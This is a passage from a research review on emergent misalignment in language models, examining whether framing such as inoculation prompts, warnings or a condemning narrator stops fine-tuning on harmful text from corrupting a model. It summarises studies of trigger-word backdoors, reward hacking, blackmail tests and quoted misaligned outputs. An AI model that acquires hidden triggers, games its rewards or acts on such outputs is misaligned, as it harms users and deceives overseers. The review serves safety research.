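Author inference and the quoted-character account both assume that a model can learn a character and not just a collection of sentences. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can teach a character. A latent variable is something that isn't observed directly but affects many things that are, as a person's temper affects his answers to all sorts of questions. The paper uses "character" for the lasting internal disposition and "persona" for its outward expression, which may appear only in some circumstances.

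In one experiment, GPT-5 answered questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were then fine-tuned on either these answers or incorrect advice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. The incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, but the evil answers barely changed them, so the models trained on evil answers had apparently acquired a disposition without losing knowledge.

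The comparison doesn't fully isolate character, because the evil answers also use different, more openly harmful words. Su and colleagues note that they studied only a few traits and model families, and that their internal measurements are correlational. In their data, the evil speaker is always the Assistant, never a quoted character.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 500 evil answers to messages containing a trigger word and 500 harmless answers to the same messages without it. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, and then became markedly more evil. A model trained on Harrow's speeches might likewise seem unaffected in ordinary conversation and turn cruel only when a request resembled one of the stories.

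### Corrupting every role or miscasting the Assistant

A model can become crueller on average in two ways. If r stands for the role that the model takes on when it answers, then

P(cruel) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(cruel | r)

*Persona corruption* raises P(cruel | r) for every role r, so the helper, the teacher and the poet all become crueler. *Role miscasting* raises P(r) for a bad role, so the model more often answers as a bully when it should answer as the Assistant, but its other characters don't change.

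Training that makes the Assistant persona crueler can produce the same misalignment rate as training that makes the model play a cruel persona more often. Suppose one model always answers as the Assistant, but its Assistant is now cruel 8% of the time. A second model answers as a bully in 10% of conversations and as an Assistant that is never cruel in the rest. If the bully is cruel 80% of the time, the second model is also cruel in 8% of conversations. An experimenter could try to tell the models apart by asking each to play a kind schoolteacher. The first model's teacher would sometimes be cruel, but the second's would stay kind as long as the instruction kept the model from answering as the bully.

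Author inference and the quoted-character account are mainly about miscasting, because each concerns which character the model takes on. Word association is closer to corruption, since it could make cruel phrases more likely whoever is speaking. A narrator's condemnation of Harrow could make the model less likely to cast the Assistant as Harrow, but it can do little to counter a phrase that has become more likely in every role.

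*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that harmful fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards darker characters, but argues that it also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. In its experiments, models played a range of personas and answered questionnaires before and after fine-tuning on harmful data, with models fine-tuned on harmless data as a comparison. The results suggest that the harmful training made the personas cruder and less varied. If training on Harrow's speeches had this effect, the model might no longer separate Harrow from the narrator who despises him, or either of them from the Assistant.

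## Experiments that give harmful answers an innocent or explicit purpose

Much of the evidence on framing comes from experiments in which the harmful text is the Assistant's own answer and the frame is the request before it. Researchers keep the answers fixed and change the request so that it either has an innocent purpose or openly asks for bad behaviour. Both changes can greatly reduce emergent misalignment. These experiments have no narrator, but they show ways a frame could protect a model, some of which have little to do with disapproval.

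### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues published the original experiment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Rates from studies with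 different questions are therefore not directly comparable.

Betley's team also built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse:

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's reply | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding tasks | Secure code | None found |
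| Educational | The task, plus an explicit request for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | None found |

The insecure and educational sets contain the same replies, so only the requests can explain the different results. Betley's team suggested that the educational set does no damage because a person can write insecure code for a class without malice. This is the author-inference account, with the Assistant treated as the author of the replies.

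The educational requests differ from the plain ones in two ways, though. They have a good purpose, and they explicitly ask for insecure code, whereas replies in the plain set betray users who wanted working code. The control therefore doesn't separate the effect of the good purpose from the effect of asking explicitly. That matters for Harrow, because a disapproving narrator gives the harmful text no innocent purpose but may well announce what is coming.

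### Weaker contrasts in other models

The educational control is informative only if the plain insecure code causes misalignment in the first place, and in many models it doesn't. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, with two runs for all but one of them. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were reliably less aligned after insecure code in both runs, by 3.1 and 4.4 points on the alignment score for DeepSeek and by 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen. Three other models showed a reliable difference in one run but not the other. If a small model behaves equally well after plain and educational training, that may be because neither had much effect on it.

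*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found no lasting advantage for the educational version in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The untrained model gave no misaligned answers, but models trained on either version gave some, so an innocent purpose didn't prevent the harm in this model. The misalignment rates are coarse, though. The judge used only about ten distinct scores, so the share of answers below 30 depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

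The researcher therefore relied mainly on a measure that needs no judge. For each unrelated question q, it compares the probability that the model assigns to a ready-made misaligned answer a⁺ with the probability of an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length:

M = average over q of [log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)]

A rise in M means the model has moved towards the misaligned answers, even if it would not yet write them. The small first-step difference between the two versions, described earlier, is a difference in M. Across groups of questions, the change in M at the first step predicted its change over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, M rose on average with both versions, and the correlations mostly reflect that M is easier to move on some questions than on others.

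Another control kept the insecure code but broke the link between requests and replies. Relative to its size, the first training step on this data pushed M up more than the step on the intact data did. Most of the push therefore comes from something other than the stated purpose, and the study doesn't establish what that is.

To find persona directions, the researcher gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in activation came from the description of the speaker. The resulting sets of directions, called subspaces, were similar across four unrelated subjects. Their average overlap was 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score less than 0.001. A model can therefore represent identical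 words differently depending on how the speaker is described. The same comparison would work on Harrow's speech in the kitchen documents, using two different narrators.

In the study's main test, removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with those for insecure and educational code, because the questions were different. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit in its training data, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

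### Misalignment that returns in a classroom

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training on the educational version left a model harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions asked in the usual way. They then added a note to the same questions saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, that the answer would contain no intentional errors, and that the purpose was legitimate. The average misalignment rate rose to 7.1%, with much higher rates on some questions. Asked about gender roles, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

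GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. Its rate was 0.3% with the classroom note and 0.4% when the question came in a coding template. GPT-4.1, however, still learned broad misbehaviour, though the innocent purpose confined it to conversations that resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

Misalignment can also appear mainly on prompts that resemble the harmful examples when those examples make up only part of the training data, as Harrow's speeches would in any realistic collection of text. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, researchers mixed insecure code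 with ordinary helpful chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of questions that asked for a reply in the form of a Python string. Without that format, the rate never exceeded 2.1%, even with 90% insecure code.

A condemning narrator might confine Harrow's influence in the same way, but the condemnation itself could then trigger it. For example, a user looking for sympathy might write, in the narrator's tone, that a head cook had gone after the youngest person in the kitchen. That message would closely resemble the text that came before Harrow's speech in training.

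### Asking for the bad behaviour outright

*Inoculation prompting* uses an explicit request without an innocent purpose. When the replies in the training data show an unwanted trait, the developer puts an instruction asking for that trait before every example. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and removes the instruction when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this with harmless traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always respond in Spanish," the trained model answered in English capitals 75% of the time under a new instruction to be helpful and concise. When the training instruction was to write in capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary type 96% of the time.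 The method is sensitive to wording, since the 75% fell to 35% when the test instruction asked only for a helpful assistant.

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets. The first contained the insecure code, the second contained examples of *reward hacking* (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task), and in the third the Assistant professed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 became misaligned on all three, even though nothing in the third was harmful. Adding the instruction almost eliminated the misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code and professed odd tastes.

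These results help separate the two features of the educational requests. The "malicious, evil" instruction gave no innocent purpose, yet it protected the model. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that the educational control is itself a form of inoculation. They found that models trained on the educational data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the plain data, and that a system message about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some misalignment, as suitable prompts do in inoculated models.

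The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Misalignment fell when the instruction used in training stated that the model's code often had a subtle error. A similar instruction, which mentioned only that the model wrote code and that users often asked for it, had no such effect. Small changes in wording also mattered, and "You are malicious" protected the model better than "You are evil".

### Why an expected answer may teach less

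Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. If the instruction already leads the model to expect malice, a malicious reply gives training little reason to change the model in general. For a single word, this follows from the loss. Suppose the model gives each possible next word a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct word has probability p, then

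∂(−log p) / ∂z = −(1 − p)

so training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − p. A word with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95. If the frame has already raised its probability to 80%, the push is only 0.20.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which developed the same method independently, tested a prediction of this idea by comparing how strongly various instructions brought out an unwanted behaviour before training with how well each one protected the model when used during training. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for harassment, and 0.90 for a false rule about restaurant reviews. These figures include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of the correlation reflects the gap between relevant and irrelevant ones.

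The harassment test used text that Harrow might have written. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on 24,000 real replies to Reddit posts, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. Training with prompts that asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response" left the model less abusive than training with the milder request for a harassing response. Asking for a response that would trigger a moderation system didn't help.

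Results from *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also fit the idea. The researchers tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech with an instruction that asked for it. The model still refused to write hate speech, and the instruction then failed to stop it from learning hate speech in training. They had more success with a small add-on to the model's weights, trained on the unwanted trait. They kept the add-on attached and fixed during the main training and removed it afterwards. An add-on filled with random numbers gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less.

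One exception is a test by Wichers and colleagues on a base model that followed instructions poorly. None of the instructions produced any reward hacking before training, but they still reduced it afterwards. The instructions may have made the hacking code somewhat more probable, but not enough for it to appear in the model's answers.

The answers a model predicts can also depend on which character is speaking. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice." Bob still spoke Spanish afterwards. When the instruction named only a helpful assistant, Bob started to speak German. Alice's name had no protective effect when the researchers skipped the first stage, so it protected Bob only because the model already associated her with German. Her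 name gave weaker protection in a second version of the experiment, where her trait was writing in capital letters.

This gives some support to the quoted-character account. If a story has established that Harrow is a bully, the model already predicts cruel speech from him, so training on his next speech may do less to make anyone else cruel. But the narrator needn't disapprove of him for this to work. A narrator can prepare the reader for Harrow's cruelty while praising it, as in "Nobody could break a boy like Harrow, and it was a joy to hear him do it." A narrator can also condemn him while giving little hint of what he is about to say, as in "The town should have got rid of Harrow years ago."

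Comparing the two kitchen documents can't separate these possibilities, because only the condemning one warns of cruelty before the speech. If models trained on the condemning documents turned out kinder, the reason might be that the warning made the speech easier to predict, and an admiring narrator who gave the same warning might work just as well. An experimenter can check for this by measuring the loss on the speech in each document before training. Equal losses wouldn't rule out every effect of the frame, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tagged statements showed.

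### How the prompts change training

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined inoculation during training in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious answers and had a judge score the trained model from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. The model scored about 92 without inoculation and about 32 when each training example carried one of three instructions that asked for evil. Neutral instructions and random sentences barely helped, leaving 95% and 97% of the trait in place.

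The loss changed as the expectation account predicts. Before training, the average loss per token on the malicious answers was 3.70. The evil instructions lowered it to 3.36, making the typical token about 40% more probable. Neutral instructions raised it slightly, to 3.83.

However, a model can also be protected without lowering the loss. Grant and colleagues tested *preventative steering*, which adds the evil persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. At the strength they mainly used, this raised the loss to 3.97, yet the trained model's score was about 33, almost the same as with inoculation. Stronger steering raised the loss further and protected better.

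The researchers then compared the direction in which training pushed the activations with the evil persona vector. Without inoculation, the push had a small component along that vector, with a cosine of 0.012, and inoculation reduced this to 0.002. However, the model became just as evil when they removed this component entirely from unprotected training, and removing it from inoculated training didn't weaken the protection. The explanation for the protection must therefore include other directions, which the researchers leave for later work.

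After training, the unprotected model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards evil along the persona vector. The inoculated model's activations had moved 2.2 units towards evil, and the steered model's had moved 7.0 units away from it. Inoculation therefore reduced the shift but did not prevent it. A condemning frame could also produce a partial shift.

Grant and colleagues also found that inoculation works better with a single fixed instruction than with several. On data that taught a model to flatter users, the trained model scored 94 for sycophancy without protection, 41 with three alternating instructions, and about 6 with only one. Part of the protection may therefore come from a link between the trait and particular words. Narrators don't repeat a fixed phrase, so their protection might be weaker. The educational requests are a partial counterexample, because they prevented most misalignment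 in GPT-4o despite varying in wording and purpose.

### Prompts that negate or forbid

An instruction that negates the bad behaviour is closer to disapproval than a request for it, but the results of several studies that tested such instructions are not reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, without naming him. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those answers. The researchers also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When it was restored, the figure approached 100%. The figure was also substantial when the test instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied a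 good deal between models.

Riché and colleagues found similar leaks in models inoculated against emergent misalignment. The models misbehaved again when given instructions that negated the training instruction, and when given others that shared only its structure or some of its words, such as a remark that good and evil are hard to define. Inoculated models respond partly to an instruction's form, not just its meaning. If frames in stories work similarly, a model that has learned to connect "shabby thing to say" with cruel speech might produce such speech after any similar sentence, whatever attitude it expresses.

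Where the negation appears in training also matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called stratified inoculation. Replies with the unwanted trait follow an instruction that requests it, while a small set of clean replies follows a variety of neutral and negating instructions. Across six combinations of model and trait, this caused less leakage than ordinary inoculation.

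Then they deliberately paired instructions with the wrong replies. Leakage rose substantially when they put replies with the unwanted trait after the neutral and negating instructions. Putting clean replies after the instruction that requested the trait had comparatively little effect. A model trained to give an evil reply after "don't be evil" learns to ignore the prohibition. The condemning document also puts harmful words next to disapproval, but its narrator is describing Harrow, not telling the Assistant how to behave, so nobody in it disobeys an instruction.

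In one case, a hostile frame did protect a model. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding an instruction to hate owls during training prevented this increase, as did an instruction to love owls, but an instruction to love birds in general did not. They conclude that the protection probably came from the word "owl" rather than the attitude towards owls. They describe this work as preliminary, and a liking for owls is a much simpler trait than cruelty.

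In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying given answers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used it to train four open models under instructions that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. They found that prohibition delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as cited by Riché and colleagues, found that inoculation with permissive instructions during reinforcement learning reduced the emergent misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. The findings are compatible because the first is about how often a model cheats and the second is about the broader misalignment that follows. A prohibition might reduce cheating and still increase that misalignment, if each remaining cheat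 is an act of disobedience.

### From a request to a narrator

In all of these experiments, the framing text is addressed to the Assistant. Even the abusive Reddit comments, originally written by people, were used as the model's own answers. A condemning narrator might protect the Assistant by making clear that the cruelty belongs to somebody else. These experiments don't test that, because none has a second speaker to whom the model could attribute the harmful words.

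None of the datasets in these experiments include a judgement of the reply after the model has read it, such as a narrator's comment that "It was a shabby thing to say to a frightened boy." In the educational requests, the user approves of the insecure code. The inoculation prompts tell the model to behave badly, and the negating prompts tell it in advance not to.

The experiments also differ in which tokens count toward the training loss. Tan and colleagues included only the replies, so their models received the instructions as input but were not trained to write them. Grant and colleagues included every token, and report that this made inoculation suppress other, harmless traits more strongly but left their main conclusions unchanged. But the extra tokens in their data were requests, many of them for evil. In a story, the extra tokens are the narrator's own sentences, so including them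 trains the model to write disapproval of cruelty. Excluding them would make a story experiment more like Tan and colleagues' design, but it would also remove one way a disapproving narrator might affect the model.

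## Experiments that attach warnings to harmful training text

A warning on insecure code resembles a disapproving narrator more than an innocent request does, because it directly condemns the harmful text. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether such warnings stop a model from learning to write insecure code and concluded that they don't.

Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on clean code mixed with a small share of material about security flaws. In one condition, vulnerable code appeared as a correct solution. In another, it appeared under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". A third condition explained the flaws in prose without any code, and a fourth mentioned them only in passing, such as in fiction about hackers. Enkhbayar then asked each model to write functions that could easily contain a flaw, such as database queries and logins.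 The last column below is a reconstruction, which the next part explains.

| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with warning text | Matching count out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 16.7% | 0% | 5 |
| Vulnerable code, presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% | 25 |
| Vulnerable code under warnings | 76.7% | 100% | 23 |
| Prose description | 33.3% | 12% | 10 |
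| Indirect reference | 23.3% | 0% | 7 |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% | 3 |

Enkhbayar describes the rates with and without warnings as statistically indistinguishable. From this, Enkhbayar infers the word-association account, in which models learn which text tends to follow a context but not why it appeared there. The practical advice is to assume that a model will learn from every example of what not to do as if it were an example of what to do.

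### How much the rates can show

The paper gives no sample size. Every rate for vulnerable code is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition, though 60 or 90 would also fit. The 12% in the table fits 60 outputs better than 30, since 7 out of 60 rounds to 12% and no count out of 30 does.

With 30 outputs, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is approximately

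0.067 ± 1.96 × √(0.833 × 0.167 / 30 + 0.767 × 0.233 / 30) ≈ 0.067 ± 0.20

The warnings might therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. With 60 outputs per condition, the margin of error would still be about 14 points. Enkhbayar used Fisher's exact test, which would have found a significant difference only if 17 or fewer of the warned model's 30 outputs had contained vulnerable code. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 6.7 points would require about 560 outputs per condition.

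By the same test, training on prose descriptions is also not significantly different from no training (10 of 30 against 5 of 30, p ≈ 0.23), yet Enkhbayar treats that doubling as a real effect. It is inconsistent to read a non-significant result as equality in one comparison and ignore it in the other. The intervals also cover only chance variation in sampled outputs, not variation between training runs, because the paper reports a single rate for each condition.

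Thirty outputs are enough to show that the model trained on code with warnings attached wrote vulnerable code more often than the untrained model, by about 60 percentage points, give or take 20. The warnings did not prevent the model from learning to write vulnerable code, but they may have weakened the learning somewhat.

### The warning came out with the code

Every output of the warned model also contained the warning. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign of rigid pattern completion without understanding. But a model that understood the warnings might write the same thing, because next-token training rewards it for reproducing the whole document, including the disapproval. In the kitchen example, such a model, when asked for a story, would write Harrow's speech and then call it shabby, keeping the disapproving stance along with the harmful passage.

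The target rate counts insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" the same as insecure code passed off as sound, but the two are very different for the question about character. Betley's replies concealed their flaws, and the concealment is what suggests malice. Insecure code with a warning on it still serves the user badly, but it doesn't deceive them.

The warning also could not work like an inoculation prompt, which is absent when people use the model, because the model wrote the warning itself. This restored the context in which vulnerable code had followed during training. Loss masking could prevent this, since a model that sees the warnings in training but isn't trained to write them would be less likely to produce them. If it still wrote vulnerable code without the warning, that would be better evidence that the warning had been useless.

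In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed passwords to a small model only in examples that gave it an incentive not to output them. The model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance. A "do not use" label carries no penalty, so it would have been surprising if the label had stopped models from reproducing the text.

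Enkhbayar asked the models only for code, so the study measured whether they reproduced their training text, not whether their disposition changed. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters. The warnings were also stock phrases, unlike a narrator's judgements.

### Shared features in a second model

To explain the result, Enkhbayar examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using an existing sparse autoencoder. Feature 8684, which a public catalogue associates with code execution, activated at 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning. It stayed below 20 for secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a vulnerability from creating one.

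But both kinds of output contain vulnerable code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. Latent #10 in GPT-4o likewise responds to a news report that quotes a sexist slogan to expose it. Other features could still respond to the warning. To show that the model represents the two cases identically, a researcher would have to look for features that differ between them and find none.

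Enkhbayar also checked that feature #8684 was not a chance discovery, using a method explained in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The method gives each feature an artificial double that has the same correlations with other features but no connection of its own to the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label clearly better than its double. Of 47 candidates, 11 passed, including #8684. This is evidence that the feature is related to the task, but the test does not measure whether the model can distinguish a warning from a recommendation.

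Another argument relies on a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. Enkhbayar trained it on vulnerable code without warnings, and it then identified the warned outputs with 100% confidence. However, the paper also reports that the probe gave a score of 0.99 to safe code that the model wrote immediately, and only about 0.10 to vulnerable code that followed a remark such as "Here is an example". The probe therefore can't be detecting vulnerability, and may just be detecting outputs that begin with code.

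There is also no sign that #8684 causes the behaviour. Suppressing or amplifying it while the model wrote did not significantly change the amount of vulnerable code. Fine-tuning the model with a group of related features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, but the paper reports no similar fine-tuning without the suppression, so the extra training alone might explain the drop.

Some figures from these later tests are hard to reconcile with the main results. Vulnerable code appeared in 88% of outputs after suppression, compared with 76.7% for the warned model in the table. In the prompt tests, telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%. If the rate started at only 7%, instructions to write secure code had little room to lower it, so their reported failure is weak evidence that they don't work.

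### Who issues the denial

A warning might work better if it came from someone the model had reason to trust. In informal fine-tuning experiments described on an online forum, simply stating that a document was false did little to stop a model from believing it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny the claim, reduced belief more. These results deserve very little weight because they involved a single claim, and when a reader objected, the experimenter agreed that the effect came largely from differences in wording, or from the model learning to disbelieve that particular fact.

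*Believe It or Not* (2025), by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, is a more careful test, and its results suggest the opposite. It studied *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented documents that treat some claim as true. The researchers rewrote a set of these documents in three versions, in which the people and institutions were well known and credible, fictional but plausible, or absent. The model came to believe the false claims equally well with all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than who made it.

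Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models rely more on a trustworthy source, but earlier training data had shown their models which source to trust. In *Believe It or Not*, the models could judge the named sources only by their existing reputations. This difference may mean that the training data has to show that a narrator is reliable, for example by repeatedly proving the narrator right about other characters. However, both experiments concern belief in facts, and *Believe It or Not* varied the source of claims but not the source of denials.

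### Warnings that assign the behaviour to a special mode

The documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* add disapproving commentary to harmful answers, but they also attribute those answers to a "quarantine" mode and describe the AI as behaving well outside it. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of these documents. They then taught it to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system message that placed it in quarantine mode.

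When tested without that message, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and similar system messages but had never seen the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, its average rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. Documents about rogue AIs or malicious users also helped, although they did not focus on risky advice.

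Harmful text with disapproving commentary can help a model withstand later harmful training. The experiment doesn't show whether the disapproval caused this, because the commentary also presents the behaviour as part of a special mode that serves research. It also doesn't show what effect the documents would have without the mode's name in the later system message. Ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better than the documents did, and broader misalignment about equally well. The documents' benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

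Prompts similar in meaning to the training messages also brought back some misalignment, even without the special token. Further training on good conduct may not remove this kind of link between certain prompts and misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but its answers to two of them were still substantially misaligned when a system message mentioned coding.

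### A benign interpretation that the model only professed

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prepare a model for learning a bad behaviour by first training it on documents that approve of that behaviour. They generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults in their tests. One is an imaginary magazine article from 2035 about how the industry learned to value reward hacking. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests then taught the model to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran.

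The documents changed the model's stated opinions. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly, kept this view more often than the original model when another model argued against it, and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet learning to cheat still made it misaligned. On a combined score from 0 to 1, which included tests of whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all coming from runs with them would be 1 in 126, about 0.8%.

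Part of this gap already existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents raised the rate of misaligned responses in the blackmail test from nearly zero to about 90%. The researchers are unsure why, and note that critics have called this kind of test unrealistic. When the blackmail test is excluded, learning to cheat raised the score from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original model and from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on the documents. The second increase is about four times the first, although the documents were meant to prevent such an increase.

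A model trained on condemning documents might likewise condemn Harrow and still treat users worse, so its stated opinion of him would be a poor measure of its disposition. Documents describing good conduct also failed to protect models against later harmful training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sporting advice, all of them became misaligned, including the one pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs.

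The same benign message did work when Jose and Stastny put it in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Models trained with it cheated but were about as aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Like the prompt, a narrator's judgement appears beside the harmful passage and not in separate documents that the model read earlier, so the failure of the documents doesn't imply that a condemning frame would fail.

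Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. To test this, they generated about 19,000 documents containing the claim that AIs which exploit loopholes tend to judge actions by their consequences. Reinforcement learning on the cheating task then made the model trained on these documents reason that way much more often, but it barely affected the original model. The idea also fits the partial success of quarantine mode, whose name was a new token with no earlier associations.

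This explanation rests on one model and one training environment, and the researchers acknowledge that a much larger set of documents might have worked. If it is right, what the model must learn from a condemning narrator is easier than what it had to learn from their documents. The model can keep associating cruel words with cruel people, because the narrator agrees that Harrow is cruel, and it needs only to learn that Harrow is somebody else.

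## Experiments that show a model the same harmful text in a prompt

Putting harmful text in a prompt and then asking an unrelated question is a quick way to check whether a model treats the text as somebody else's words. The model's weights stay the same, but the text can still affect the reply because models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used in-context learning to compare different presentations of the same harmful answers.

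### The same answers as demonstrations or documents

The experiments used sets of eight answers that recommended either risky investments or dangerous sports. In the demonstration version, the prompt showed each answer as an assistant's response to a user's question, followed by a new question and a space for the next response. In the document version, the prompt showed the same answers word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The new question came from a list of 64, and a judge model scored the reply using the same thresholds as Betley's team.

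The main model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After finance demonstrations, 30.6% of its replies were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after finance documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The differences are 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 20 to 41 and 22 to 42. In one example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if it had seen demonstrations, but suggested learning a few basic phrases if it had seen documents.

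Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of answers for each subject, and demonstrations did more harm in every set. If the presentation made no difference, the chance of all ten gaps being in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

Some of the 64 questions concern money or danger, so a model that had only picked up bad investment advice might do badly on them. On the 35 questions that concern neither, the rates were 28.6% and 1.1% for finance, and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. Two people also labelled 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. The final labels showed the same pattern, with 31.3% of replies misaligned after finance demonstrations and 26.3% after sports demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents.

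Gemini might have ignored the documents because they were irrelevant to the question. In a separate test, a search system supplied a mixture of harmful and safe documents in response to questions about finance and sports. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, still only 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. These rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt instructed the model to follow the behaviour in the documents.

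### Labels and instructions to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including layout, headings and the empty space for a reply. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight finance answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each:

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
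| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0% |
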